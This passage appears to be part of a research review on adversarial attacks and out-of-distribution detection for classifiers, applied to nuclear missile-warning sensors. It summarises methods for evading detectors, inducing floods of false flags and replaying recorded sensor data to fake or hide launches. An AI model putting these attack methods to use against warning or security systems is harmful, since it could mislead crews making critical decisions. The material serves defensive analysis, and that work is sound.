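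His argument was stronger in 2022 than it is now. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, cite experiments in which AI models became more robust when they did more computation before answering. They also prove that, for certain tasks, a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input can beat every defence that fixes its model in advance. However, they designed those tasks for the proof, which relies on cryptographic assumptions, and each input in them has many valid answers, whereas an input to a warning classifier has only one correct label.

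Gluch and colleagues prove that any classification task a small enough system can learn has a defence that withstands every attacker with far less computing power than the defender, an attack that fools every defender with far less computing power than the attacker, or both. The attack hardly changes how often those defenders flag inputs. "Far less" means roughly the square root, so if the stronger side had a million units of computing power, the weaker would have about a thousand. The result therefore doesn't establish which side would win between two states with similar resources. The guarantees are also loose. In one worked case, the defence only ensures that an attacker either causes errors on at most 54% of inputs or shifts the flag rate by at least 0.1 percentage points.

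### Certified detectors

A certified detector comes with a proof, for particular inputs, that every altered version within the budget will get either the right label or a flag, so it doesn't rely on tests against known attacks. Sheikholeslami and colleagues built one in 2021 by adapting earlier methods for certifying classifiers. With a budget of 8 steps on CIFAR-10, they could give this proof for 37% of images.

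The best comparable classifier had proven robust accuracy of 39% at 4 steps. By Tramèr's converse, this implies a slow detector with 39% at 8 steps, almost the same as Sheikholeslami's fast one. When both budgets are doubled, the detector reaches 32% at 16 steps and the classifier 33% at 8. Tramèr takes the close match as support for his view that detection is easier by about a factor of two. He also warns that the theorem is less informative here, because computing time clearly helps with certification. With unlimited time, one could certify an image by checking every altered version of it.

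With the attacker's budget fixed at 8 steps, detection raises proven accuracy from 33% to 37%. According to *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023), the benefit of certified detection is greatest for large perturbations. But even with detection, 63% of these small, simple images have no guarantee at 8 steps, though many of them might survive real attacks.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) extends the approach by giving the network several outputs that mean "detected" instead of one. Training for this kind of proof can be slow, and here it took 3,200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images.

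*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) adds a detector to an existing classifier, which could suit a military buyer who can't retrain a supplier's model. Lipschitz-margin analysis compares the classifier's margin, which is the top label's lead in score over the next label, with a limit on how fast the scores can change as the input changes. If the lead is 6 points and can shrink by at most 2 points per unit of distance, no change smaller than 3 units can alter the label. In tests on CIFAR-10, the detector flagged far fewer ordinary images than a method based on adding random noise. It also worked better when the classifier had been trained on adversarial examples.

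Its certified percentages are a weaker guarantee than Sheikholeslami's, though. They give the share of successful attacks that the detector rejects with a valid certificate, measured on about 500 altered images per budget from one standard attack. Sheikholeslami's 37% is the share of images that are safe from every possible attack within the budget.

### Where the theorem stops

The proof fails for adversarial patches because it needs a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure for patches, the number of adjacent pixels covered, does not. Two 100-pixel patches in opposite corners of an image are each a small change, but a single patch that covered both corners would have to cover most of the image. The sizes of the two small patches therefore add up to much less than the size of the single patch needed to make both changes at once, which violates the triangle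 inequality.

A similar problem could arise in missile warning. The natural way to measure a physical disguise is by its difficulty, but that may not be a true distance, which has to be the same in both directions. Making a launch look like a cloud may be much harder than making a cloud look like a launch. The theorem applies more naturally to an attacker who changes the numbers in a data stream, but only if something limits how much the attacker can change them.

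The factor of two can also be useful. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives the record for robust classification on CIFAR-10 as 66.6% at 8 steps, while Tramèr gives it as about 79% at 4 steps. A detector could therefore reach 79% at 8 steps, 12 points more than the best classifier, without implying a breakthrough in classification. When Palumbo and colleagues let a small network reject inputs near a boundary, its robust accuracy at 8 steps rose from 44.8% to 63.4%, even against an attack designed to defeat this defense. If a detector forced an adversary to double the change to a missile's heat signature, the disguise might become impossible or only slightly harder, and nobody has published a test that would show which.

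### Guarantees with no limit on the attacker's changes

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves that a system that can abstain can keep its errors low even when the attacker can replace inputs with anything. The proof assumes that there are two labels and that the correct rule for assigning them belongs to a known family of rules that isn't too complex. Complexity here is the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible combination. The correct rule must stay the same after training, and the training inputs must be independent samples from one source, with correct labels. The system must also see a whole batch of new, unlabelled inputs before it decides which to reject.

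The method needs a batch because an attacker who finds one input that the classifier gets wrong can submit it thousands of times. Each copy may look ordinary, and only the cluster is suspicious. The method first trains a classifier, then looks for another rule in the family that agrees with it on all the training inputs but disagrees on many of the new ones. It rejects the inputs they disagree on and repeats the search until no such rule disagrees on more than a small share of the batch.

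With n training inputs and n new ones, and a probability δ that the guarantee fails, two rates are each at most

√((2d/n) × log₂ 2n) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ).

One error rate is the share of the batch that the system accepts and mislabels. The correct rule is in the family, so if the classifier mislabeled too many accepted inputs, the search would find a rule that disagreed with it and would continue. The other error rate is the share of the original inputs, before the attacker changed any, that the system would reject. The method never rejects a training input, so it is unlikely to reject many others from the same source.

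The limit on rejections therefore applies only to inputs that the attacker leaves unaltered. The system could reject every altered input, and it may also reject every input from an unfamiliar natural source. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that no fixed limit is possible, because sometimes a system should reject most of what it sees.

This guarantee falls far short of what missile warning needs. With d = 10 and a million inputs of each kind, the formula gives about 2%, or up to 20,000 accepted errors and 20,000 needless rejections. Since the error limit applies to the whole batch, ten disguised missiles among a million inputs could all be accepted and misclassified without violating the guarantee. Reducing both rates to one in a million would take about a quadrillion inputs of each kind. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some families, no method could do much better. For a large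 neural network, d can be in the millions, so with a million inputs the formula's limit would exceed 100%.

The guarantee also weakens if no rule in the family is perfect. If the best rule is wrong on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee that the error and rejection rates will both stay below √(η/8), which is about 3.5% when η is 1%.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on handwritten letters. Half of the test images were near-copies of a few letters that the classifier got wrong. A standard network with an abstain option accepted and mislabelled these copies. With a suitable threshold, the new method rejected mostly the copies. The method did much worse on harder images. When Palumbo and colleagues attacked it on CIFAR-10 at 8 steps, its best robust accuracy was 14.5%, with a setting that effectively turned rejection off. Other settings gave almost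 zero.

Palumbo and colleagues did better by combining the two lines of theory. Their system trains on the unlabelled batch as well as the training data, then rejects inputs near a boundary, as in Tramèr's converse. It reached 73.9% against their strongest attack, which they note is below the 79% that would have made the result suspicious. Most of the improvement came from rejection, since the system still reached 72.5% without the batch but only 51.6% without rejection.

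A warning crew couldn't wait for a batch of inputs to build up before getting a verdict on one of them. For such cases, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running their method afterwards, for example once a day on the images that a filter has already labelled. Warning operators could similarly search old sensor records for clusters of inputs that someone may have planted, but this would be too late to help with the alarm itself.

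## Can a detector recognise inputs unlike anything in its training data?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors catch most inputs that look nothing like their training data. They miss many OOD inputs that resemble it, and attackers have got altered inputs past nearly all of these detectors. They address a different problem from the detectors covered so far, because an OOD input may involve no adversary and a manipulated input may look ordinary. Whether an OOD detector flags an input is therefore only weak evidence of whether someone has tampered with it.

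Researchers divide OOD inputs by how far they are from the training data. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) describes near-OOD images as ones that look similar to the training images but show something else, and far-OOD images as ones that differ in both appearance and content. For a classifier of dog breeds, a breed missing from the training data would be near-OOD and a handwritten digit would be far-OOD. For a warning classifier, a new North Korean missile might be near-OOD and a burst of electronic noise might be far-OOD.

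### How the main scores work

Developers can add any of the following scores to a finished classifier without retraining it. The classifier computes a raw score z for each label, then turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With K labels, the probability of label k is

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)).

The oldest method treats an input as suspicious if its maximum softmax probability, the highest probability the classifier gives to any class, is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it on the assumption that classifiers are more confident about familiar inputs. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a CIFAR-10 classifier whose confidence averages 99% on CIFAR-10 images and 53% on images from elsewhere. But networks are sometimes highly confident about images that people can't recognise as anything.

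ODIN adds two steps to better separate ordinary inputs from OOD ones. It divides the raw scores by a large number (1,000 in the tests below) before converting them into probabilities. It also changes the input very slightly, in the direction that most raises the top probability, which usually rises more for ordinary inputs than for OOD ones. With only two labels, as in a warning classifier, the top probability depends only on the difference between the two raw scores, so the division doesn't affect which inputs look most suspicious, and any benefit would have to come from changing the input.

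The energy score also takes account of how large the raw scores are:

s(x) = −log(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)).

Suppose a warning classifier gives "attack" and "harmless" raw scores of 10 and 8 for one input, and 2 and 0 for another. The top probability is 88% for both, but the energy is about −10.1 for the first input and −2.1 for the second. Networks usually give larger raw scores to familiar inputs, so the second input is more likely to be unfamiliar.

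Distance scores use the classifier's inner layers instead. Let φ(x) be the list of numbers that one layer computes for the input x, μ_c the average list for training inputs with label c, and Σ a matrix that records how much those numbers vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance, as defined by Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, is

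d(x, c) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

An input is suspicious if it is far from every label's average. The matrix used to calculate distance gives more weight to differences in directions where ordinary inputs hardly vary. If ordinary inputs typically vary by 1 unit in one direction and 10 in another, a difference of 5 units adds 25 to the distance in the first direction but only 0.25 in the second.

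To set the threshold, developers usually compute the score for a set of ordinary inputs and choose the value that lets 95% of them through. This requires no OOD examples, but it fixes the false-positive rate at 5%, or 50,000 flags for every million ordinary inputs. Researchers then report the miss rate, which is the share of OOD inputs that also get through. They call it the false-positive rate at 95%, because they count acceptance as the positive result. They also report the AUROC, which is the percentage of the time that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random ordinary one (guessing gives 50).

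### Results near to and far from the training data

The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a model that matches images with text. Such detectors flag an image if it matches unrelated words too well compared with the names of the ordinary labels. The table shows the detector's miss rates when it lets through 95% of ordinary images. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 labels, NINCO contains hand-checked photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and Textures contains pictures of surfaces.

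| Ordinary images | Near-OOD images | Missed | Far-OOD images | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 37% | MNIST digits | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 60% | MNIST digits | 0.01% |
| ImageNet | NINCO | 61% | Textures | 18% |

These results probably overstate how well a warning detector could perform, because there is no large public dataset of captioned infrared tracks for training a similar model.

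Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder near-OOD test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. They collected 655 images that had one of the 1,000 labels but showed something else, such as a small fish called a Denison barb labelled "electric ray". They paired eight ImageNet classifiers with 21 detection scores, including all those described above except ODIN. The best combination missed 64% of the images. With the weakest classifier, even the best score missed 80%. They also tried models that match images with text, but every combination still missed at least 51%. The test is deliberately hard, because its images had already misled the people who labelled them, but it may still be the best analogy for a new missile that closely resembles a known one.

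Results on photographs are also a poor guide to other kinds of data. Krumpl and colleagues report that detectors that do well on everyday photographs often do much worse on medical and industrial images. One reason is that the most useful layer of the network varies between datasets. When they used example OOD images to weight the layers, the early layers got the most weight for one medical collection and the later layers got the most for ImageNet. Tuning a detector on one kind of unfamiliar input may therefore make it worse at catching another.

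Small differences in design matter too. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that, with CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, a Mahalanobis detector combining several layers had an AUROC of 46.7 on near-OOD images, which is worse than guessing, and 66.5 on far-OOD images. But newer versions of the Mahalanobis distance performed best on six of the eight classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested.

Noise in the data can make a detector fail even without an attacker. In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) added random noise to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images and tested how well eight existing detectors could tell the two collections apart. The detectors' AUROCs fell from between 76 and 100 on clean images to between 54 and 61 on noisy ones. A new batch of satellites might have a similar effect. Some researchers now test for part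 of this problem. For example, *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) includes altered versions of familiar images that a good detector should accept.

### Limits on learning from ordinary data alone

Better engineering may not remove all of these errors. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved that in some settings no method can learn to detect OOD inputs if the OOD classes are unknown during training. They did this by finding a condition that every learnable case must meet.

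In a simplified example, ordinary inputs come in two kinds, A and B. In one world, every OOD input is of a third kind, C, so the best detector accepts A and B and flags C. In another world, the OOD inputs are forgeries that look exactly like B and greatly outnumber the genuine B inputs, so the best detector flags B. The training data contain only ordinary inputs, so they are the same in both worlds no matter how many inputs are collected. Any learning method will therefore produce the same detector for both worlds, and that detector will do badly in at least one of them.

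Fang and colleagues add that some of the conditions behind their theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, also consider the existing theory very pessimistic. A strict definition of learning requires a single amount of training data to be enough for every case under consideration. They show that several negative results become positive if the amount may differ from case to case. Positive results of this kind would be less reassuring for the developers of a warning detector, who wouldn't know which case they were in and so couldn't tell whether they had enough data.

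### Making a novel input look familiar

An attacker can start with an OOD input and alter it until the detector accepts it. Sehwag and colleagues did this to the detector ODIN, using a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and the usual 95% threshold. ODIN caught more than 78% of unaltered images from each of five other sources. They then altered ImageNet images so that the classifier would confidently give each one a randomly chosen label. ODIN missed 68.8% of these images when each pixel could change by up to 8 brightness steps, and 97.4% when the limit was 16 steps.

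The attack could get past ODIN without targeting it directly, because ODIN uses high confidence as a sign that an input is familiar. Making the classifier confident in a wrong label therefore also makes the input look less suspicious. The attack worked less consistently when it started from random noise. At 16 steps, ODIN missed only 4.2% of the altered noise images with one network but nearly all of them with another.

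A second detector relied on a classifier trained to give low-confidence predictions on artificial OOD images. It missed at most 47.5% of the altered images and caught some even when the attack had no limit. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that their attack got little information from the network about how to change the images, so a better attack might succeed more often.

Training a classifier to resist adversarial examples doesn't solve the problem either if it uses only altered versions of ordinary images. One classifier trained this way gave the attacker's chosen label to 22.9% of altered CIFAR-10 images, but to 87.9% of altered noise images.

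In more recent tests on CIFAR-10 by Stoica and colleagues, an attack with a budget of 8 steps reduced the average AUROC to 3.8 for the maximum softmax probability, 3.2 for energy and 5.6 for ODIN. Scores this far below 50 mean the detectors nearly always rated the altered OOD images as more ordinary than the in-distribution ones.

All these attacks add faint patterns that are unlikely to occur in nature. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, looked for more realistic OOD images that detectors would accept. They trained an image generator on photographs of house numbers, which none of the CIFAR-10 labels cover, and searched its output for the images that a detector scored as least likely to be OOD. The search needed only those scores, not the detector's parameters.

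A Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 99.3 on real photographs of house numbers, but only 16.9 on generated ones. Simpler changes to the real photographs also lowered its AUROC, to 74.7 when they were rotated, shifted and stretched, and to 48.4 when their colours were adjusted. The most robust detector, CSI, fell only from 99.8 to 89.3 on generated house numbers, but scored 48.4 on generated faces.

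Small pixel changes lowered the AUROC of ATOM, a detector trained to withstand them, only from 99.6 to 99.2, but on generated images of house numbers it fell to 61.6. An adversary who stages a scene for a satellite would choose among realistic scenes rather than add invisible noise, so resistance to small pixel changes may not be the most important protection. The adversary would still need the detector's scores, or a good copy of the detector, to know which scene to choose.

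### Detectors designed to resist attack

Developers of robust detectors usually train them on altered images. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) used a small two-dimensional model to show that training against OOD inputs disguised as ordinary ones gives no real protection against ordinary inputs altered to look OOD, and vice versa, so the training has to cover both. They also tested how well four older robust detectors, including ATOM and ATD, could tell CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 under attacks with a budget of 8 steps. When they altered only the OOD images, the four had AUROCs of about 50 to 60, and their own detector, HALO, had 67.5. When they altered the ordinary images as well, ATOM fell to 0.1, ATD to 35.0 and HALO to 48.9, slightly worse than guessing.

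Mirzaei and Mathis report much better results for their detector, AROS. They first train a classifier to resist attacks and then create artificial OOD examples from unlikely combinations of its internal values, so they need no OOD images. A later stage gradually moves an input's internal values towards a resting point for ordinary inputs or one for OOD inputs, like a ball rolling into the nearer of two valleys. A small change to the input should not affect which resting point it reaches. On the same two collections, AROS had an AUROC of 88.2 with no attack and 80.1 when the researchers altered both ordinary and OOD images by up to 8 steps.

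In that test, ATD scored 37.1 and ATOM 1.6. These are close to the HALO results, so two separate teams have found that both older detectors fail against this attack. No outside team appears to have published an attack on AROS. Mirzaei and Mathis tested it themselves with several strong attacks, and its lowest AUROC on this pair was 76.4. When they trained a similar design without the rules that create the resting points, it scored only 17.6 under attack. Those rules may make the detector stable, or they may make it hard for attackers to calculate which changes would help, an obstacle that attackers have overcome in several earlier defences. An outside test would be needed to tell which.

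The performance of the robust detector in *RODEO* (2025) can depend heavily on the OOD examples used in training. On CT scans of the head, its AUROC under attack was 1.3 when those examples were everyday photographs and 68.6 when they were artificial examples adapted to the scans. Generic OOD examples would probably be just as unhelpful for infrared tracks. RODEO's published AUROC under attack with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data is 70.2, but Mirzaei and Mathis measured 37.8 in their comparison with CIFAR-100. They attribute differences of this kind to their stronger attacks and to OOD images closer to the training data.

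ROSS, Stoica and colleagues' detector, needs no retraining. It adds random noise to 25 copies of an input, takes the median score and treats the input as more ordinary if the scores are high and stable. At 8 steps, its best version had an AUROC of 58.8 against disguised OOD images and missed 82% of them. The attack targeted the underlying score rather than ROSS as a whole, so an attack adapted to ROSS might do better.

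### A flagged attack and an unflagged forgery

None of these experiments used missile-warning data. The following two arguments are inferences from how the detectors work.

Nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so a novelty detector may flag the event that the warning system exists to report. Whether it does depends on what it examines. If it scores one track at a time, each missile in a large attack might look like a familiar test launch. If it scores the combined picture, the input might include hundreds of simultaneous launches from several regions, perhaps with some satellites damaged or jammed. That would be far from anything in the training data, and detectors catch such far-OOD inputs most reliably.

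A flag would still bring the attack to the crew's attention, and the crew should review every automatic "attack" verdict anyway. But they would know only that the data were unusual, which would also be true if a sensor had failed. The classifier was supposed to save them time, but it would save none when they needed it most. Operators couldn't fix this by raising the threshold until a mass attack went unflagged, because every input with a lower score would go unflagged too.

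The second argument is that false signals can be realistic. An attacker who had broken into the data stream could replay a recording of a genuine launch. The probabilities, energy and internal values would all be ordinary, because the recording is an ordinary input that has arrived at the wrong time. As with the forgeries that look exactly like B, a better score would not help. The attacker could also hide a real launch by replaying a recording of a quiet sky, which is probably the most ordinary input.

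Other checks might catch a replay. The satellite could sign its data with a cryptographic code that includes the time, or software could search the archive for exact copies. Slight changes to the recording would defeat the archive search, and signing wouldn't help if the attacker inserted the recording before the satellite signed the data. Radar might then be the only independent check.

### Could simulations and test launches fill the gap?

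Developers could add simulated attacks to the training data, or combine recordings of single test launches into artificial mass attacks. A large number of missiles would then no longer be novel in itself. This would probably make the detector less likely to flag a real attack, but only to the extent that the attack resembled those the developers had imagined.

The closest evidence on that point comes from computer-network security. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), researchers trained a neural network to recognise attacks in records of network traffic. When they altered known attacks within a fixed limit, the network still detected 94.6% of them in the worst case. When they left a whole family of attacks out of the training data, it detected only 22.8% of that family on average. The network was a classifier rather than a novelty detector, and network traffic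 is very different from infrared data. But the result suggests that training on many variations of known attacks may do little to prepare a system for a new kind.

Developers of a warning system could run the same sort of test by removing every launch of one missile type, or every simulated attack above a certain size, from the training data, then retraining the system and seeing how it handles the missing cases. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* estimates that this requires only a few extra training runs. It recommends reporting each run separately, because the results can vary a lot, and using a realistic false-positive rate. The test can only leave out kinds of attack the developers already know about.

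A detector may rely on quirks of simulated data, like MNIST's blank borders, and then flag a real attack that lacks them. The same quirks could inflate test results. Rozumnyi and colleagues warn that when OOD images come from a different source than the ordinary ones, detectors may exploit incidental differences between the sources. If developers test a detector on real background data and simulated OOD inputs, it may catch the OOD inputs only because they are simulated.

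Test launches avoid this problem, but a typical test involves one or a few missiles launched from a known site in peacetime. Combining recordings of several tests would not reproduce jamming, damaged satellites or a weapon its owner has never tested in view of foreign sensors.

Training the detector on simulations or test launches does not help against replayed data and could make forgery easier. Adding more kinds of attack to the training data makes the detector less likely to flag a real attack, but it also gives an adversary more kinds to imitate without being flagged.

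## Could an attacker trigger a flood of flags on purpose?

In experiments on photographs, attackers who know a detector's parameters can often make it flag ordinary inputs. If flags arrive faster than operators can review them, the detector becomes a burden just when they need it. Tools for flooding computer-security analysts with false alarms have existed since 2001. There is no public record of anyone trying this on a nuclear warning system, so everything below about missile warning is inference.

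### How a good score can hide the problem

Tramèr's robust risk with detection counts a flag on any altered input as a success for the defense. Suppose a detector accepts every unaltered input but flags any input that has been even slightly altered. No attacker could get a wrong label past it, so its robust risk would be no higher than the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs. But an attacker who could add a little noise to the data could make the detector flag everything, and its robust risk would stay the same.

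*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* gives a close example in CCAT, a method that trains a classifier to have low confidence in altered images and then rejects images with low confidence. On MNIST digits, it rejected only 1.82% of unaltered images. An attacker who could change each pixel by up to 40% of the brightness range would have failed to get wrong labels past it about three times out of four (its robust accuracy with detection was 75.5%). But an attacker who only wanted to trigger flags could have done so for 99.3% of the test images by changing each pixel by at most 2% of the range.

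### One goal instead of two

To trigger a flag, an attacker only has to push the suspicion score above the threshold τ, whatever label the classifier would have given. Getting a wrong label accepted requires fooling the classifier and evading the detector at once, and those goals often conflict.

Suppose a detector flags every input within 3 units of the boundary between two labels, and an input lies 10 units from that boundary. An attacker can cause a flag by moving the input 7 units towards the boundary, but has to move it more than 13 units to get a wrong label accepted. If the operators widen the flagged zone to 5 units on each side, those distances become 5 and 15. Widening the zone of this kind of detector therefore makes it harder to get a wrong label accepted and easier to cause a flag, by the same number of units.

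Combining detectors so that any one of them can flag an image has a similar effect. Li and Li did this, as did He and colleagues. An attacker has to get past every detector to avoid a flag, but can cause one by tripping only the most sensitive detector.

The attacker may also need less information. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes a hypothetical medical system that uses a model's uncertainty to decide whether there is enough data to diagnose a patient. An attacker could raise the uncertainty for every patient without having medical knowledge or knowing the correct diagnoses.

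An attacker can also cause flags without fooling the detector, by supplying inputs that really are strange instead of altering ordinary ones. OOD detectors are most reliable on such inputs, so the attacker can count on getting flags. Better training could make a detector less likely to reject slightly altered ordinary inputs, but it shouldn't stop the detector from flagging strange ones, because that is its purpose.

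### Experiments on induced flags

The most direct evidence comes from *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020). Earlier researchers had disguised OOD images as ordinary ones. Chen's team also altered ordinary images so that OOD detectors would reject them. They give the example of a self-driving car that doesn't respond to a slightly altered stop sign because its detector rejects it.

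The tests covered detectors for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs. The attacker knew all the parameters but could change each pixel by only 1 brightness step out of 256. Against detectors that rely on the classifier's confidence, the attack pushed the label probabilities towards equality on ordinary images and raised one label's probability on out-of-distribution images.

The best existing detector for CIFAR-10 combined ODIN with a classifier that had also trained on a large collection of miscellaneous images. With the threshold set so that 95% of ordinary images pass, it missed 4.2% of OOD images without an attack and 99.0% with one. Chen and colleagues then trained a classifier on altered versions of both ordinary and miscellaneous images, a defence they call ALOE. Combined with ODIN, this classifier missed 4.5% without an attack and 41.6% with one.

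These percentages count OOD images that got through, not ordinary images that the detector flagged. The attack altered both kinds of image at once, and the published results don't separate its effects. But another published measure, the average of the share of ordinary images flagged and the share of OOD images accepted, limits how many false flags there could have been. It is taken at the threshold that minimizes this average. Under attack, it was 47.8% for the older detector, where guessing gives 50%, and 12.7% for the defended one. Neither share can be more than twice the average, so at that threshold the defended detector flagged at most about a quarter of the altered ordinary images. An attacker might still get up to about 100 flags by altering 400 ordinary inputs.

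The defence was less effective against larger changes and on harder images. The average error on CIFAR-10 rose to 27.6% at 4 brightness steps. On traffic signs, it was 1.8% at 1 step and 9.2% at 4 steps, but on CIFAR-100 it was 36.2% even at 1 step. A warning classifier, like the traffic-sign classifier, has fewer labels than CIFAR-100, but that is a weak reason to expect results on infrared tracks to be similar to those on traffic signs.

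Chen's team also altered CIFAR-10 images to fool the classifier rather than the detector. The detectors flagged between 4% and 13% of them, not much more than the 5% of unaltered ordinary images they are set to flag. So the detectors, which were easy to confuse on purpose, also gave little warning of a standard attack on the classifier.

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that lowers a network's confidence in its correct answers and raises its confidence in its wrong ones. The attack leaves every label unchanged, so operators who monitored only accuracy would not notice it. For the same reason, the changes to the images can be smaller than in an ordinary attack, which has to push an image from one label to another. After changes of at most 0.5% of the brightness range, almost all of the 20% of answers that one ImageNet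 classifier was most confident in were wrong.

Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a classifier trained with an option to abstain. One version normally mislabelled 0.12% of the CIFAR-10 images it accepted, but 8.0% under attack. They kept the share of accepted images fixed, so they measured errors rather than flags. If operators used a fixed confidence threshold instead, the half of the attack that lowers confidence in correct answers would produce flags. An attacker who wanted only flags could skip the other half and would not need to know which answers were correct. Standard training on adversarial examples gave little protection.

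*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) uses the term "underconfidence attack" for an attack that triggers flags on purpose. It classes this as a threat to availability, because people would start to disregard the system's output, but it implements only the opposite attack, which makes a system overconfident. In *ConfGuard*, which covers industrial maintenance, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) treat forced escalation to a human as a separate aim an attacker might have, because it stops an automated system from doing useful work even when no decision changes.

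Systems that learn when to defer to humans have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) attacked the component that decides who should handle each input, and named overloading experts as a danger. An attacker could, for example, send extra cases to a specialist who is paid per case and shares the profit with the attacker. On CIFAR-100, the system's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 17.2% when the attack sent images to the wrong experts, and to 13.4% when it sent them to a deliberately weak one. A new training method lowered accuracy without an attack to 67.0%, but raised it to 49.8% and 64.8% under the same two attacks. The results show that an attacker can control who gets an input, but they don't show what happens when one person gets too many, because the experts were simulated and never got tired or fell behind.

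### Charging for flags the attacker causes

A better measure would penalise a system for flags that an attacker can easily cause. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* proposes one, called the total robust loss. An accepted wrong label has a loss of 1, and a rejection has a loss ℓ(r) that depends on r, the size of the change to the input. The measure takes the highest loss among all altered versions of each input within the perturbation budget ε, then averages these losses over all inputs.

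The loss for a rejection is highest for an unaltered input and never increases as the change gets larger. The reasoning is that a system should be able to label a slightly altered input correctly, whereas rejection may be the best it can do with a heavily altered one. One version charges 1 for rejections caused by changes up to some fraction of the budget, and nothing beyond that. Another uses a sliding charge, such as

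ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)².

If the budget is 8 brightness steps, a rejection caused by a 2-step change has a loss of 0.56, and one caused by a 6-step change has a loss of 0.06.

The table compares CCAT with two other methods. One trains a classifier on adversarial examples and rejects images it classifies with low confidence. The other, CPR, uses the same training but rejects images close to the boundary between two labels, as Laidlaw and Feizi's simplest method does. The middle column shows the ordinary robust risk with detection. The next column also counts rejections caused by changes of up to 5% of the budget as full errors.

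| Images | Method | No charge for induced flags | Charge for flags from tiny changes | Sliding charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CCAT | 16.8% | 92.6% | 94.5% |
| MNIST | Low confidence | 6.0% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| MNIST | CPR | 4.2% | 4.2% | 13.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CCAT | 72.3% | 100% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Low confidence | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CPR | 42.9% | 42.9% | 43.8% |

CCAT does far worse when induced rejections count against it. On CIFAR-10, changes of less than half a brightness step, too small for an ordinary image file to store, were enough to make it reject images. Tiny changes barely affect the other two methods. CPR's loss on MNIST triples when the penalty for rejection varies with the size of the change, because CPR tends to reject images with larger changes.

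CPR resists tiny changes because it flags only inputs in a narrow zone near the classifier's decision boundary. Suppose an attacker can change an input by up to 8 units, every ordinary input is correctly labelled and at least 6 units from the boundary, and the flagged zone extends 2 units on each side. The attacker then needs a change of at least 4 units to cause a flag. They also can't get a wrong label accepted, because a change of 8 units carries the input at most 2 units past the boundary, where CPR still flags it. But this requires a classifier that already keeps ordinary inputs well away from the boundary, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that researchers don't know how to build one even for small photographs.

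The total robust loss has two weaknesses for missile warning. A flag takes the same amount of a crew's time whether the attacker changed the input slightly or heavily, so the size of the change is useful only as a rough guide to how easily the attacker can cause flags. The measure also averages over separate inputs, so it gives the hundredth flag in ten minutes the same weight as the first, although the hundredth may do much more harm.

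### Alert floods in network security

Computer-security staff have dealt with deliberate floods of false alerts for a quarter of a century. A network intrusion detection system compares traffic with signatures, which are patterns of known attacks, and alerts an analyst when it finds a match. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2008) recounts that in March 2001 the FBI warned about Stick, a program that automatically flooded these systems with false alerts. Stick and a similar tool, Snot, read the signatures published with Snort, a free detection system, and generated traffic to match them. A flood could fill the system's storage, trigger alerts faster than the system could send them, or leave the analyst unable to tell real attacks from false ones.

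The defences all had drawbacks. Snort's developers made it track connections and ignore traffic that didn't belong to one. A flooder then had to send at least three messages for each alert instead of one, and find a computer on the network that would reply. But some real attacks need only a single message. To catch those, their signatures still had to check messages outside any connection, so a flooder could still trigger them with single messages.

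Another defence was to narrow the signatures. An operator could look for attacks on a certain kind of server software only in traffic addressed to servers that run it. That removes many useless alerts, but the operator no longer learns when someone tries the same attack on other machines.

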